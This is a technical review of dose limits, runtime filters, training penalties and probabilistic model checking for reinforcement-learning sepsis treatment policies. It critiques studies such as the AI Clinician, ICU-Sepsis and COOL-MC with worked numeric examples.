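| **Recommended until 20:00** | Norepinephrine up to 0.13 µg/kg/min (now 0.06) and 120 mL of fluid |
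| **Goal** | Alive after 90 days |
| **Recent inputs** | Mean arterial pressure 61 mm Hg and heart rate 108 (both 4 minutes old); urine 110 mL in the last 4 hours; 2.6 litres of fluid since admission |
| **Old inputs** | Lactate 3.4 mmol/L (6 hours 20 minutes old); creatinine 1.9 mg/dL (10 hours 30 minutes old) |
| **Not used** | Heart ultrasound, skin temperature, control of the infection's source, agreed limits on treatment |
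| **Similar patients** | 240, of whom 18 received this treatment |
| **Usual care** | 300 mL of fluid and norepinephrine up to 0.05 µg/kg/min (96 of the 240) |
| **Pressure at least 65 in the next step** | 13 of 18 on this treatment (72%); 58 of 96 on usual care (60%) |
| **Alive after 90 days** | 15 of 18 on this treatment (83%, 95% interval 61 to 94%); 72 of 96 on usual care (75%, 65 to 83%) |
| **What would change the advice** | With lactate below 2.6 or pressure above 67, the policy recommends norepinephrine up to 0.05. Creatinine between 1.0 and 3.0 makes no difference. |

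The sheet has no written rationale. Its last row comes from recalculating the recommendation with different inputs, so the doctor can see what the dose depends on. Here it depends on a lactate value that is more than six hours old. A new lactate result could remove the recommendation to raise the norepinephrine, so the doctor should take a blood sample before raising it. The creatinine value is also old, but this decision doesn't require a new one.

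If the new lactate is still 3.4, the doctor has to decide how much weight to give the results from the 18 patients. Their survival was eight percentage points higher than under usual care, but the standard error of that difference is about ten points. Their doctors may also have given them less fluid because they had weak hearts, which the policy's inputs don't include. An ultrasound can show whether this patient's heart is weak too. If it is, the 18 are probably a better guide to his treatment than the 96. Otherwise, the recommendation to give less fluid has much less support.

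## What limits can be placed on a policy's doses?

Fixed dose limits protect a patient even when no doctor has time to read the recommendation sheet. If a hospital limits how much norepinephrine may rise at once, a few lines of software can enforce this, whatever the policy has learned. Bounded execution means setting such limits, outside the learned policy, on what it may recommend or carry out. The clinical papers use other names, such as safety constraints, filters or shields. Several papers instead build the limits into the policy's training, which gives weaker protection.

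### From advice to a running pump

The danger of a bad recommendation depends on what happens if nobody reacts to it. If the system only shows advice, the dose doesn't change. If it prepares an order for a doctor to confirm, the doctor can approve the wrong dose with one click, and a tired doctor may do so out of habit. If it adjusts the pump directly, the dose changes unless somebody stops it.

The sepsis studies in this section cover only policies that advise doctors. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe a workflow in which the doctor chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, sees the policy's doses, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation before the doctor chooses. Asking for the doctor's choice first takes extra time, but it lets researchers measure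 how often the advice changes that choice.

Blocking advice is also much easier than blocking a command to a pump. If a filter withholds advice, the patient's current treatment continues. A pump's controller must still set a rate when the filter blocks a command, so it needs a safe fallback. Stopping norepinephrine would not be safe, because the body clears half the drug within minutes and blood pressure can fall sharply. The controller would probably have to hold the last rate a doctor approved and alert staff.

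### What a limit can restrict

The simplest limits forbid certain doses in certain conditions. For example, a rule might forbid withholding vasopressors while giving hardly any fluid when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mm Hg. Such a rule is easy to write, but the threshold is hard to choose. Some patients also need unusual treatment, so the system needs a way for doctors to record exceptions. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high.

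Limiting how much the dose can change at each step prevents sudden jumps. The limit should be set per hour rather than per step, because a policy that may add 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine at each step can add 0.4 in four hours if staff query it hourly. A limit can also be too strict. If the dose can rise by only 0.1 every four hours, going from 0.05 to 0.50 takes five steps, or 20 hours, which is far too slow for a patient in worsening shock.

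Cumulative limits are mainly useful for fluid, because ordinary doses can add up to many litres over a stay. The count has to include fluid given in the emergency department or with medicines. The hospital must also decide whether to limit total intake or fluid balance, which is intake minus losses, mostly urine.

Another kind of limit allows only treatments that doctors gave often enough to similar patients. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) adds such constraints to a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC-III. Whether a treatment is allowed can depend on the exact rule. For the heart surgery patient that Ji's group examined, doctors had given the recommended treatment 6 times out of 632. A minimum of five occurrences would allow it, but a minimum share of 1% would just exclude it.

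The system should also withdraw its advice after a set time, or earlier if a key reading changes or someone adjusts the drug, because a dose calculated at noon may be wrong by two o'clock. Advice on norepinephrine should expire sooner than advice on fluid, because norepinephrine has a half-life of minutes and infused fluid has one of hours.

Finally, the system needs a rule for when the limits exclude every treatment. It can fall back on the most common treatment for similar patients, or it can give no dose and refer the decision to a clinician. Referral is safer, because a patient for whom every option breaks a limit is unlikely to be typical. But if the limits are too tight, the system will have no advice for the sickest patients.

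Some limits concern the patient's condition rather than the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* also scores policies on a safety cost, based mainly on whether the simulated patient's lactate exceeds a threshold. People can write limits by hand or, as Fang and colleagues do, infer them from recorded treatment.

### The best dose among those permitted

A runtime filter checks every recommendation before it reaches the clinician or the patient. In its simplest form, it chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value among those that pass every limit:

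$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, C(s_t,\,h_t)} Q(s_t,a)$$

The set of permitted treatments, $C(s_t,h_t)$, depends on the patient's state $s_t$ and on the history $h_t$ needed to apply the limits, such as the last norepinephrine dose and the total fluid so far. If the set is empty, the system refers the patient to a clinician. In its diabetes and sepsis experiments, *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* also enforces hard constraints while the policy is running.

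The formula is flawed because each Q-value is calculated as if the policy could choose freely at later steps, when the filter will restrict those choices too. Suppose that a small dose now has a Q-value of 70 because the policy would give a very large one at the next step, while a moderate dose now has a Q-value of 60. If the filter will later block the very large dose, the small dose may be worth only 50, but the filter still picks it because its Q-value is higher.

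Developers can avoid this by applying the same limits when they calculate the Q-values:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in C(s')} Q_C(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation with the maximum taken only over permitted treatments. The state must include the history that the limits depend on. If it omits the previous dose, the model cannot account for which doses the filter will permit next.

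### From a raw recommendation to a permitted dose

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man has a mean arterial pressure of 53 mm Hg. He is on 0.10 µg of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and has received 5.4 litres of fluid since admission. The hospital has set these limits, which are purely illustrative and not clinical advice:

- If the pressure is below 55, the patient must receive a vasopressor or at least 80 millilitres of fluid in four hours.
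- Norepinephrine may change by at most 0.20 in four hours.
- Total fluid since admission may not exceed 6 litres.
- At least 20 similar patients must have received the treatment.

The table lists the six treatments with the highest Q-values for the next four hours:

| Fluid (mL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Q-value | Similar patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.79 | 71 | 6 | Blocked: sudden change, too much fluid, too few patients |
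| 120 | 0.79 | 68 | 31 | Blocked: sudden change |
| 850 | 0.14 | 64 | 58 | Blocked: too much fluid |
| 30 | 0 | 62 | 44 | Blocked: too little treatment at low pressure |
| 120 | 0.27 | 60 | 74 | Permitted |
| 320 | 0.14 | 59 | 120 | Permitted |

The raw recommendation is 850 millilitres of fluid and 0.79 of norepinephrine. The filter replaces it with 120 millilitres and 0.27.

A simpler filter would reduce each dose to its highest permitted amount, giving 600 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.30. This is closer to the raw recommendation but not necessarily better. In the AI Clinician's grid, it combines the highest fluid level with the second-highest vasopressor level. That combination is not among the six in the table, so the model ranks it below both permitted treatments.

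Now suppose the patient has already received 6 litres. The limits block every treatment that includes fluid, and they also block giving nothing. If each dose of norepinephrine without fluid was given to fewer than 20 similar patients, no permitted treatment remains. The system should then show the doctor which limits blocked the treatments, because a patient with dangerously low pressure who has reached the fluid limit needs prompt attention.

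### Penalising sudden changes in training

Developers can also discourage unsafe doses while the policy is learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) retrained Raghu's network with small changes and looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level. The median dose at that level is 0.786 µg per kilogram per minute. The network recommended at least one such jump for 756 of 2,160 test patients (35%). Doctors had made such jumps for 57 of those patients (2.6%).

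They then added the latest change in dose to the network's inputs and a penalty to its loss:

$$\lambda_2 \max\big(|\Delta v| - 0.75,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the penalty's strength. The retrained network recommended a jump for 170 patients (7.9%), a reduction of 77.5% but still about three times the doctors' rate. A filter with the same threshold would have removed all the jumps, as long as another dose was available.

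The threshold also allows very large dose increases. A rise from the second-lowest level (median 0.04) to the highest (0.786) is a change of 0.746, so it isn't penalized. A policy could therefore go from zero to the highest level in two steps without either increase counting as sudden.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. As printed, the penalty term changes only when a different treatment gets the highest Q-value. Training adjusts the network in tiny updates, most of which leave the top treatment the same, so the term would have almost no effect on what the network learns. Unless the code handles this differently, most of the improvement may have come from the extra input. The new policy also recommended vasopressors less often, in 24% of steps instead of 38%, which leaves fewer opportunities for large jumps in dose.

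The change lowered the model-based estimate of the network's value from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors' policy. About three-quarters of the estimated advantage over doctors disappeared. The original estimate may have been too high because so few records contain sudden jumps in dose, so the drop doesn't show that such jumps help patients.

### A safety case for one hazard

The 2021 study built a safety case around the same network. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant looked for what could go wrong at each stage of the clinical workflow. They identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, including delays, wrong drugs and sudden changes in dose.

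They listed 19 possible causes for sudden changes alone, only five of which concern how the policy was designed or trained. The others include a kinked line, a failed pump, a syringe without the drug in it, and test results from the wrong patient. A filter on the policy's recommendations can't stop a kinked line from interrupting the drug, so the team relies on other protections for that, such as the pump's alarm. They also listed the case where the policy recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because they trust the policy too much.

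The safety case openly leaves the argument about fluid and the other five vasopressor hazards for later work. Its central requirement, that sudden changes must be "close to clinician practice", is less convincing because it gives no number. Jia and colleagues judge that 8% of patients is close enough to the doctors' 3%. Someone else could reasonably disagree, and a maximum rate set in advance would have been a stronger test.

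### Four hazards and a retrained AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a similar approach to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts defined four hazards, two of which use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The table shows how often doctors gave the hazardous treatment when the condition occurred in the MIMIC-III training data:

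| Condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Hazardous treatment | Doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 54% of 29,089 |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Over 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, fluid balance over 10 litres | Over 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37% of 9,409 |

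Doctors left half of the cases of very low blood pressure untreated, and they are very unlikely to have overlooked so many. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well. Others may have been dying patients whom the data preparation failed to exclude. Some of the decisions labelled "unsafe" were therefore sensible.

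To make the policy safer, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever doctors had made one of the four hazardous decisions, then retrained the policy. In 984,269 data points, doctors made these decisions 21,489 times (2.2%). The original AI Clinician would have made them 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times (1.9%), 12% less often than the doctors.

That is a small improvement for a rule meant to prevent obviously dangerous doses. The policy will still recommend a treatment with a 30-point penalty if its estimated value before the penalty is more than about 30 points above that of the next-best treatment. The AI Clinician's clusters can weaken the penalty further, because the policy must give the same advice to everyone in a state. If 40% of the patients in a state have a pressure below 55, withholding treatment there incurs an average penalty of only 12 points. A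 filter that checks each patient's pressure avoids this problem.

Festor and colleagues argue that the safety gain reduced performance only slightly. The median estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. These figures are hard to believe. If survival and death still count as +100 and −100, a value of 0 means that about half of the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 requires almost everyone to survive and leave intensive care within a step or two. In the 2018 study, the doctors' policy had a value of 56.9. The counts of hazardous recommendations are more useful because they don't depend on off-policy evaluation.

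### Limits on averages and limits on each dose

Instead of choosing a fixed penalty, researchers can set a maximum for the expected number of violations and let training find the penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,\big(V_c^\pi - \bar c\big)$$

$V_r^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $V_c^\pi$ is its expected number of violations, and $\bar c$ is the permitted number. Lagrangian optimisation raises the penalty $\lambda$ during training while $V_c^\pi$ exceeds $\bar c$, and lowers it otherwise.

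The constraint applies to an average over patients, as do the constraints Yan and colleagues use to keep a policy within the data. An average of 0.5 violations per stay can mean that half the patients have one violation each, or that one patient in twenty has ten. A runtime filter instead checks every dose for every patient.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combine the two approaches by training a policy with implicit Q-learning and Lagrangian penalties, then passing its choices through a runtime filter. They test it in the ICU-Sepsis simulator with four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. Without the filter, the policy violated a constraint 22.88% of the time, the lowest rate of the methods they compared. The filter reduced the rate to 0.41%. They report this as a 97.2% reduction, although the two rates imply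 98.2%.

These results are strong evidence that penalties in training don't replace a filter that checks each decision afterwards. The best of the trained policies still broke the rules in more than a fifth of cases, and the filter produced almost all of the improvement.

The constrained policy barely outperformed random treatment on survival. It kept 78.4% of simulated patients alive in ICU-Sepsis, which Zhang and Mi call competitive, while a policy that picks treatments at random keeps 78% alive and the best possible policy keeps 88% alive. The constraints may rule out most of the treatments that do well in the simulator, or the learning method may have found little to improve. The result doesn't show that following the guidelines increases deaths, because ICU-Sepsis does not reliably show which treatments work in real patients.

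The filter also changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. Researchers therefore need to evaluate the policy together with the filter's rules, since an estimate for the policy alone would not describe the system a hospital would use.

Including the limits in training is still useful because a policy trained without them may depend on treatments that the filter will block later, as in the example of the small dose worth only 50. Training with the same limits helps the policy find good treatments within them, while the filter enforces them.

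### Offering several treatments

The two permitted treatments in the worked example have Q-values of 60 and 59, which is far too small a difference to justify showing only one of them. Tang, Modi, Sjoding and Wiens suggest offering the doctor every treatment that is nearly as good as the best. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), they call this a set-valued policy:

$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^\pi(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

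$V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $\zeta$ is the margin. With a margin of 5% and a best value of 80, the doctor sees every treatment worth at least 76. The doctor can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

Tang and colleagues define $Q^\pi$ by assuming that the doctor will always pick the worst listed treatment at later steps. Ordinary Q-values assume the best treatment at every later step, so if the list included every treatment whose ordinary Q-value was above the threshold, losses could accumulate when the doctor chose worse ones. Losing 5% at each of 18 steps could leave only about 40% of the original value. Their guarantee that the total loss stays within the margin applies when rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. Sepsis data meet neither condition,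 so the method is only an approximation for them.

They tested it on 20,940 MIMIC-III patients, using most of the AI Clinician's design. On the advice of a critical care physician, they changed the fluid levels so that the highest starts at 2 litres in four hours instead of 530 millilitres, which makes limits on large doses much more meaningful. In each state, they allowed only treatments that occurred at least five times, with the most common treatment as a fallback. With a margin of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. On average, healthier patients had more options than sicker ones.

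Estimated values were 3% or 8% lower than with the single best treatment, depending on the estimator. The larger problem is that the margin is tiny compared with the errors in the Q-values. A 5% margin on a value of 80 is 4 points, while an average outcome based on ten patients has a standard error of about 25, so the list of treatments depends partly on chance.

The doctor still needs fixed limits because, in some states, Tang and colleagues' method rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. They suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. That may be true on average, but a doctor would not regard the two options as interchangeable for a particular patient. A filter could remove both extremes before the doctor sees the list.

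### Ruling out treatments

A system can also warn against bad treatments without trying to find the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do, and its method looks for treatments that are likely to lead to one. Bad treatments should be easier to identify from patient records than the best treatment, since the records may show that one dose tends to end badly without showing which other dose is best.

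They train two networks. One receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discount. If its Q-value for a treatment, $Q_D$, is −0.3, the patient has an estimated 30% risk of death even with the best possible care afterwards. The other network receives +1 for survival and estimates the best achievable chance of recovery. The first network's values give an upper limit on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

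$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If death is at least 80% likely after a treatment, the rule lets a policy choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. In a true dead-end, every treatment leads to death ($Q_D$ = −1), so the rule permits none. A policy that always chooses the same treatment in a given state would break the rule whenever that treatment carried any risk of death, because it chooses the treatment 100% of the time. In practice, the method raises a red warning flag when the estimated risk of death is at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%, and a yellow flag when they reach 15% and 85%.

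Fatemi and colleagues used data from 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and set aside 15% of the patients for testing. A day before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it identified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

Far more patients survived than died, so even those low error rates can produce a large share of false alarms. In the test data, 2.7% of the 282 patients who died is about eight people, and 0.2% of the 2,660 survivors is about five. If the rates apply to these groups as a whole, more than a third of the patients who seemed beyond rescue two days ahead went on to survive.

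Confounding by severity can also affect which treatments are ruled out, since the network may flag a dose as dangerous only because the sickest patients received it. Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last record of a patient who died, including patients who asked to stop treatment. The network may therefore treat signs of a decision to stop treatment as signs that recovery was impossible.

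*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) has since applied the method more narrowly, to drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its system warns doctors about high-risk patients and advises against high-risk drugs. Because the method only identifies treatments to avoid, it suits this task better than sepsis treatment, provided that doctors have a less harmful drug to choose instead. A patient in septic shock may have no low-risk option. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use a flag on its own to deny a patient treatment, and that even a red flag does not prove the patient will die.

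## Can the limits be verified, and what harm do they leave?

Before relying on dose limits, a hospital needs to know whether the software always enforces them and what happens to patients when it does. Enforcement is fairly easy to check. The filter in the last worked example uses only the patient's blood pressure, current norepinephrine dose and total fluid, plus whether enough similar patients received each treatment. With pressure in steps of 1 mm Hg from 20 to 150, norepinephrine in steps of 0.01 up to 1, and fluid in steps of 0.1 litres up to 10, there are about 67 million cases across the 25 treatments, and a computer can test them all in minutes. If no forbidden dose gets through, the filter is correct for every input at that precision.

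This result requires no assumptions about how patients respond to treatment, so it can't show whether they do well. Determining that takes a model of the patient, and probabilistic model checking can compute exact answers from such a model.

### How model checking works

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a stated requirement. Engineers use it for systems with noisy sensors or hardware that wears out. For a treatment policy, it starts from a Markov decision process like the ones researchers build from hospital records.

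Gross gives a toy version with four states. A patient starts in state 0, where the doctor can choose treatment A or B. After A, 70% of patients move to state 1 and 30% survive. After B, 40% move to state 1 and 60% die. In state 1 only A is available, and 80% of patients survive.

The analyst first fixes the policy, for example "always give A". No choices remain, so the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. The software builds this chain from the starting state by following every transition possible under the policy until it finds no new states.

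Next, the analyst states a property. In plain words, it might be "What is the probability that the patient eventually survives?" In probabilistic computation tree logic, the usual notation, this is

$$P_{=?}(\Diamond\, \mathit{survived})$$

The diamond means "eventually". To find the answer, the software solves one equation per state. If $x_s$ is the probability of survival from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, then

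$$x_s = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, x_{s'}$$

with $x = 1$ for survival and $x = 0$ for death. In the toy model, $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_0 = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86$. Simulating 1,000 patients would give roughly the same number with a standard error of about one percentage point. Model checking has no sampling error, only a tiny numerical one.

The software can also search over all policies for the highest or lowest probability. Here the best policy saves 86% of patients and the worst, which starts with B, saves 32%. Other properties describe the course of treatment, such as $\neg\,\mathit{high\_sofa}\;\mathcal{U}\;\mathit{survived}$, which means that the patient survives without entering a state with severe organ failure.

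Limits on totals can also be checked. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the probability of reaching a goal before a running total passes a threshold. If the total is litres of fluid, this gives the probability that a patient survives on no more than six litres.

### COOL-MC and the sepsis simulator

The tool COOL-MC builds the chain for a trained policy and passes it to Storm, the model checker that Volk and colleagues describe. Gross applied COOL-MC to the ICU-Sepsis simulator, first calculating what any policy could achieve and then examining one trained neural network in detail.

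Across all policies, the survival probability ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. No policy can bring the probability of entering a state with a high SOFA score below 0.4428, or a low-pressure state below 0.5274. Gross calls these outcomes unavoidable, but the figures include patients who are already in such a state when the simulation starts. "High" and "low" here mean the top and bottom quarters of values, not clinical thresholds.

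The network first learned to copy the simulator's optimal policy, then trained on 25,000 simulated patients. During this training, a shield replaced any suboptimal choice with an optimal one. Gross calls this safe reinforcement learning, but "safe" here means optimal in the simulator, and the shield enforced no clinical limit on dose.

The chain for this network has 717 states and 35,045 transitions. The full model has the same number of states, with 112,821 transitions, so fixing the policy made the model smaller but did not rule out any state. These are the main results for the trained policy:

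| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.8751 |
| The patient survives without ever receiving fluid or a vasopressor | 0.2159 |
| The patient at some point gets the highest fluid level and no vasopressor | 0.5414 |
| The patient at some point gets the highest level of both | 0.1029 |

The network's survival probability equals the best possible one, so it copied the optimal policy very well. The other rows describe how it treats patients, which the survival figure does not show. A hospital would first want to know how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. Gross mentions this question but does not report the answer.

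Gross concludes from COOL-MC's explanations that the network may mainly continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Gross removed one input at a time from the network, rebuilt the chain and recalculated survival. Survival fell by far the most when the removed input was the amount of fluid given over four hours. In a separate test, which shuffled each input's values between states, this variable mattered most in 93.4% of states.

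A simpler explanation may be that ICU-Sepsis's state variables include the fluid given in the current four hours, since it follows the AI Clinician's data preparation. Luo's team removed that variable from their own data. Each state would then contain mostly patients who received similar amounts of fluid, and few other fluid levels would occur often enough to be admissible, so the network could use the variable to identify the available choices. At the bedside, the amount would not be known yet because the fluid would not have been given. Either explanation is a good reason not to use the policy, and neither could be detected from its perfect score.

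### A proof about the simulator

The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the ICU-Sepsis simulator, but it would hold for real patients only if the simulator's transition probabilities were right. Choudhary and colleagues show that these probabilities are sensitive to how the simulator is built. When they lowered the number of occurrences required for a treatment to be admissible from 20 to 5, the best possible survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, and the average stay under the best policy grew from 11 steps to almost 25.

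Model checking would have confirmed the 96% just as exactly. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policies relied on rare treatments that happened to end well. To test this, they removed treatments at random and recalculated the results, which varied more with the lower threshold.

Small errors in the probabilities can also build up over many steps. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's board game that players win 63% of the time with the best strategy. If the probability of each face of the die may be off by 1/36, or 2.8 percentage points, the best chance of winning could be anywhere from 43% to 80%. In ICU-Sepsis, a treatment can count as admissible with 21 records. If half of those patients moved to a certain state, the estimated probability of that move has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

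Analysts can replace each transition probability with a range and calculate the worst case, using the interval models that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes. The paper's definition allows a transition only if the lowest probability in its range is above zero, so the worst case can't include an outcome that the model leaves out. A model may leave out a rare complication because no patient in the data had it. If a treatment causes a complication in 5% of patients, there is a 34% chance that none of 21 treated patients will have it. The ranges also don't correct for confounding.

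The ICU-Sepsis simulator is least informative about the doses that limits are meant to prevent. It gives every inadmissible treatment the average effect of the admissible ones, so a simulated massive overdose is no worse than ordinary care. The minimum survival of 63.3% is the worst result of treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and real patients could do much worse.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that most verification methods work on simplified versions of the policy and its environment, so what a guarantee means depends on what the simplification keeps. ICU-Sepsis keeps one state every four hours, so no property checked on it can cover a blood pressure collapse that starts at one o'clock and is over by three.

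Model checking is still useful for finding faults. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to bridge maintenance, argues that odd behaviour found in a small model is a property of the policy and may appear outside that model. This is plausible for the network's dependence on one fluid variable, but it isn't a reason to expect the same survival rate elsewhere.

### A filter makes a new policy

Gross writes a policy with a shield as a separate function. With $C(s)$ as the set of permitted treatments,

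$$\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in C(s) \\ \mathrm{correct}\big(\pi(s),\, C(s)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy to evaluate is $\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}$, because it determines the treatments patients receive. In the toy model, if treatment A breaks a limit in state 0, the filter replaces it with B, and survival drops from 86% to 32%. The 86% figure is still correct for the unfiltered policy, but no patient is treated under that policy.

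The toy model exaggerates the size of the effect but not how often it could occur. Zhang and Mi's filter changed about 21% of their policy's decisions. If these changes were independent, about 12% of patients with nine-step stays would have no decisions changed. Each changed dose can also lead to states that the unfiltered policy would rarely reach.

Adding a filter also means redoing the off-policy evaluation. When the filter changes a recommendation, different patients' recorded treatments match it, so researchers have to recalculate every importance-sampling weight. If the filter blocks every option and calls a doctor, the doctor's decision becomes part of the treatment policy. Researchers then have to assume what the doctor would choose, such as the most common treatment for similar patients.

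Limits that depend on history make model checking harder as well. COOL-MC handles only policies that choose from the current state. Checking a limit on sudden vasopressor changes requires adding the previous level to the state, which can increase ICU-Sepsis's 716 states to 3,580. Adding total fluid in half-litre steps up to nine litres can raise this to about 68,000. Storm could probably handle that many, but each state's transitions would have to be estimated from very few patients unless the model assumed that the added history doesn't affect how patients respond.

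### Harm within the limits

A filter can work as designed and still allow harmful treatment, because it relies on the same measurements as the policy. A blood pressure sensor placed 10 centimetres too low adds about 7 mm Hg to the reading. A patient with a true pressure of 50 mm Hg therefore appears to have 57, and the filter does not apply its rule for pressures below 55. The same happens if the reading of 57 is an hour old and the pressure has since fallen to 50.

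Body weight is another weak point, since doctors often set doses per kilogram. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock* cites evidence that emergency staff estimate weight unreliably. If an 80-kilogram patient is recorded as weighing 100 kilograms, a limit of 0.50 µg of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute allows about 0.63 µg per minute for each kilogram the patient actually weighs.

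Limits can also cause harm by blocking a dose that the patient needs. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* gives its policy a guideline rule that doctors should start vasopressors if blood pressure remains low after adequate fluid. Enforced as a hard limit, the rule would block vasopressors until the patient had received the fluid. But the Society of Critical Care Medicine notes that patients in unstable shock may need both at once, and for them the limit would delay a drug they urgently need.

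Doses that are each harmless can add up to a harmful total. A policy that gives 500 millilitres every four hours, or 125 millilitres an hour, never reaches the AI Clinician's highest fluid level, yet after 72 hours the patient has received 9 litres. Festor and colleagues' rule against excessive fluid would not stop it either, because the rule applies only when the surplus is above 10 litres and the rate is above 240 millilitres an hour.

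Doctors make similar mistakes, so comparing a policy's decisions with theirs may not reveal the problem. *Fluids in sepsis* describes a study of intensive-care practice in which half of the patients who did not respond to a first dose of fluid were given more. A filter on total fluid can stop further accumulation but cannot reverse it. HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children* reports that the 2026 guideline now covers active removal of fluid after the first phase of treatment. None of the AI Clinician's 25 treatments removes fluid.

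### Limits from disputed guidelines

Hospitals will often take limits from guidelines, but many recommendations are too uncertain to enforce automatically. The suggested initial dose of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram is a conditional recommendation, a type that Prescott and colleagues describe as "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement". *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* notes that the guideline gives no target volume after that first dose. Any limit on total fluid is therefore the hospital's own judgement.

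Guidelines also change. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics* appeared in 2026 but uses the 2021 edition, whose pressure target for adults in septic shock is 65 mm Hg. A filter that required more vasopressor whenever pressure was below 65 would override good care for a 70-year-old at 62 mm Hg, which is within the range the 2026 edition suggests for older patients.

Some limits are not based on a guideline. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) trains a sepsis policy to keep lactate at or below 8.5 mmol/L, a threshold chosen partly to avoid restricting the policy too much. A patient at 8 mmol/L, four times the lactate threshold for septic shock, is extremely ill but still within the limit, so staying within it is weak evidence that treatment is going well.

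### How strict should limits be?

The best argument for strict limits is that they don't depend on the Q-values. Learned policies can recommend absurd doses and assign them high estimated values, and no off-policy estimate is reliable enough to rule this out. A fixed limit stops such doses even if everything the policy learned is wrong. Yan and colleagues make the related point that constraints in training protect patients only as far as the model's assumptions hold.

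The argument against strict limits is that they will block treatment most often for the sickest patients, who most often need unusual doses and have the fewest similar cases in the records. Undertreatment is also harder to notice than an overdose, because a sudden jump in norepinephrine appears in the record, while a dose that the limits blocked may leave no trace.

These arguments apply to different limits. Hardly any doctor would defend an unexplained jump from no norepinephrine to the highest level in a stable patient, so blocking it does little harm. Doctors reasonably disagree about a seventh litre of fluid, so a warning that gives a reason is better than a block in that case. If the system controls a pump, more limits have to be hard, because there may be nobody there to read a warning.

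### Tests before use

Fault injection, which means feeding the system deliberate errors and observing what it does, can help determine how strict a particular limit should be. Testers can freeze the blood pressure reading, delay a lactate result by six hours, swap two patients' records or enter a weight in pounds as kilograms. With the weight error, an 80-kilogram patient appears to weigh 176 kilograms, so a fluid dose of 30 millilitres per kilogram becomes 5.3 litres instead of 2.4. For each fault, the testers record whether the system notices it, how long that takes and which doses get through in the meantime. Gross says that COOL-MC can perturb a policy's inputs and recalculate its results, but he did not do this for sepsis.

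Replay runs the policy and its filter on past cases, using only the data available at each moment. Running the doctors' own doses through the filter is also useful. Doctors broke Festor's rule on very low blood pressure in 54% of cases, and a filter with that rule would have flagged each one. Someone has to read a sample of these cases to find out whether the doctors or the rule was wrong.

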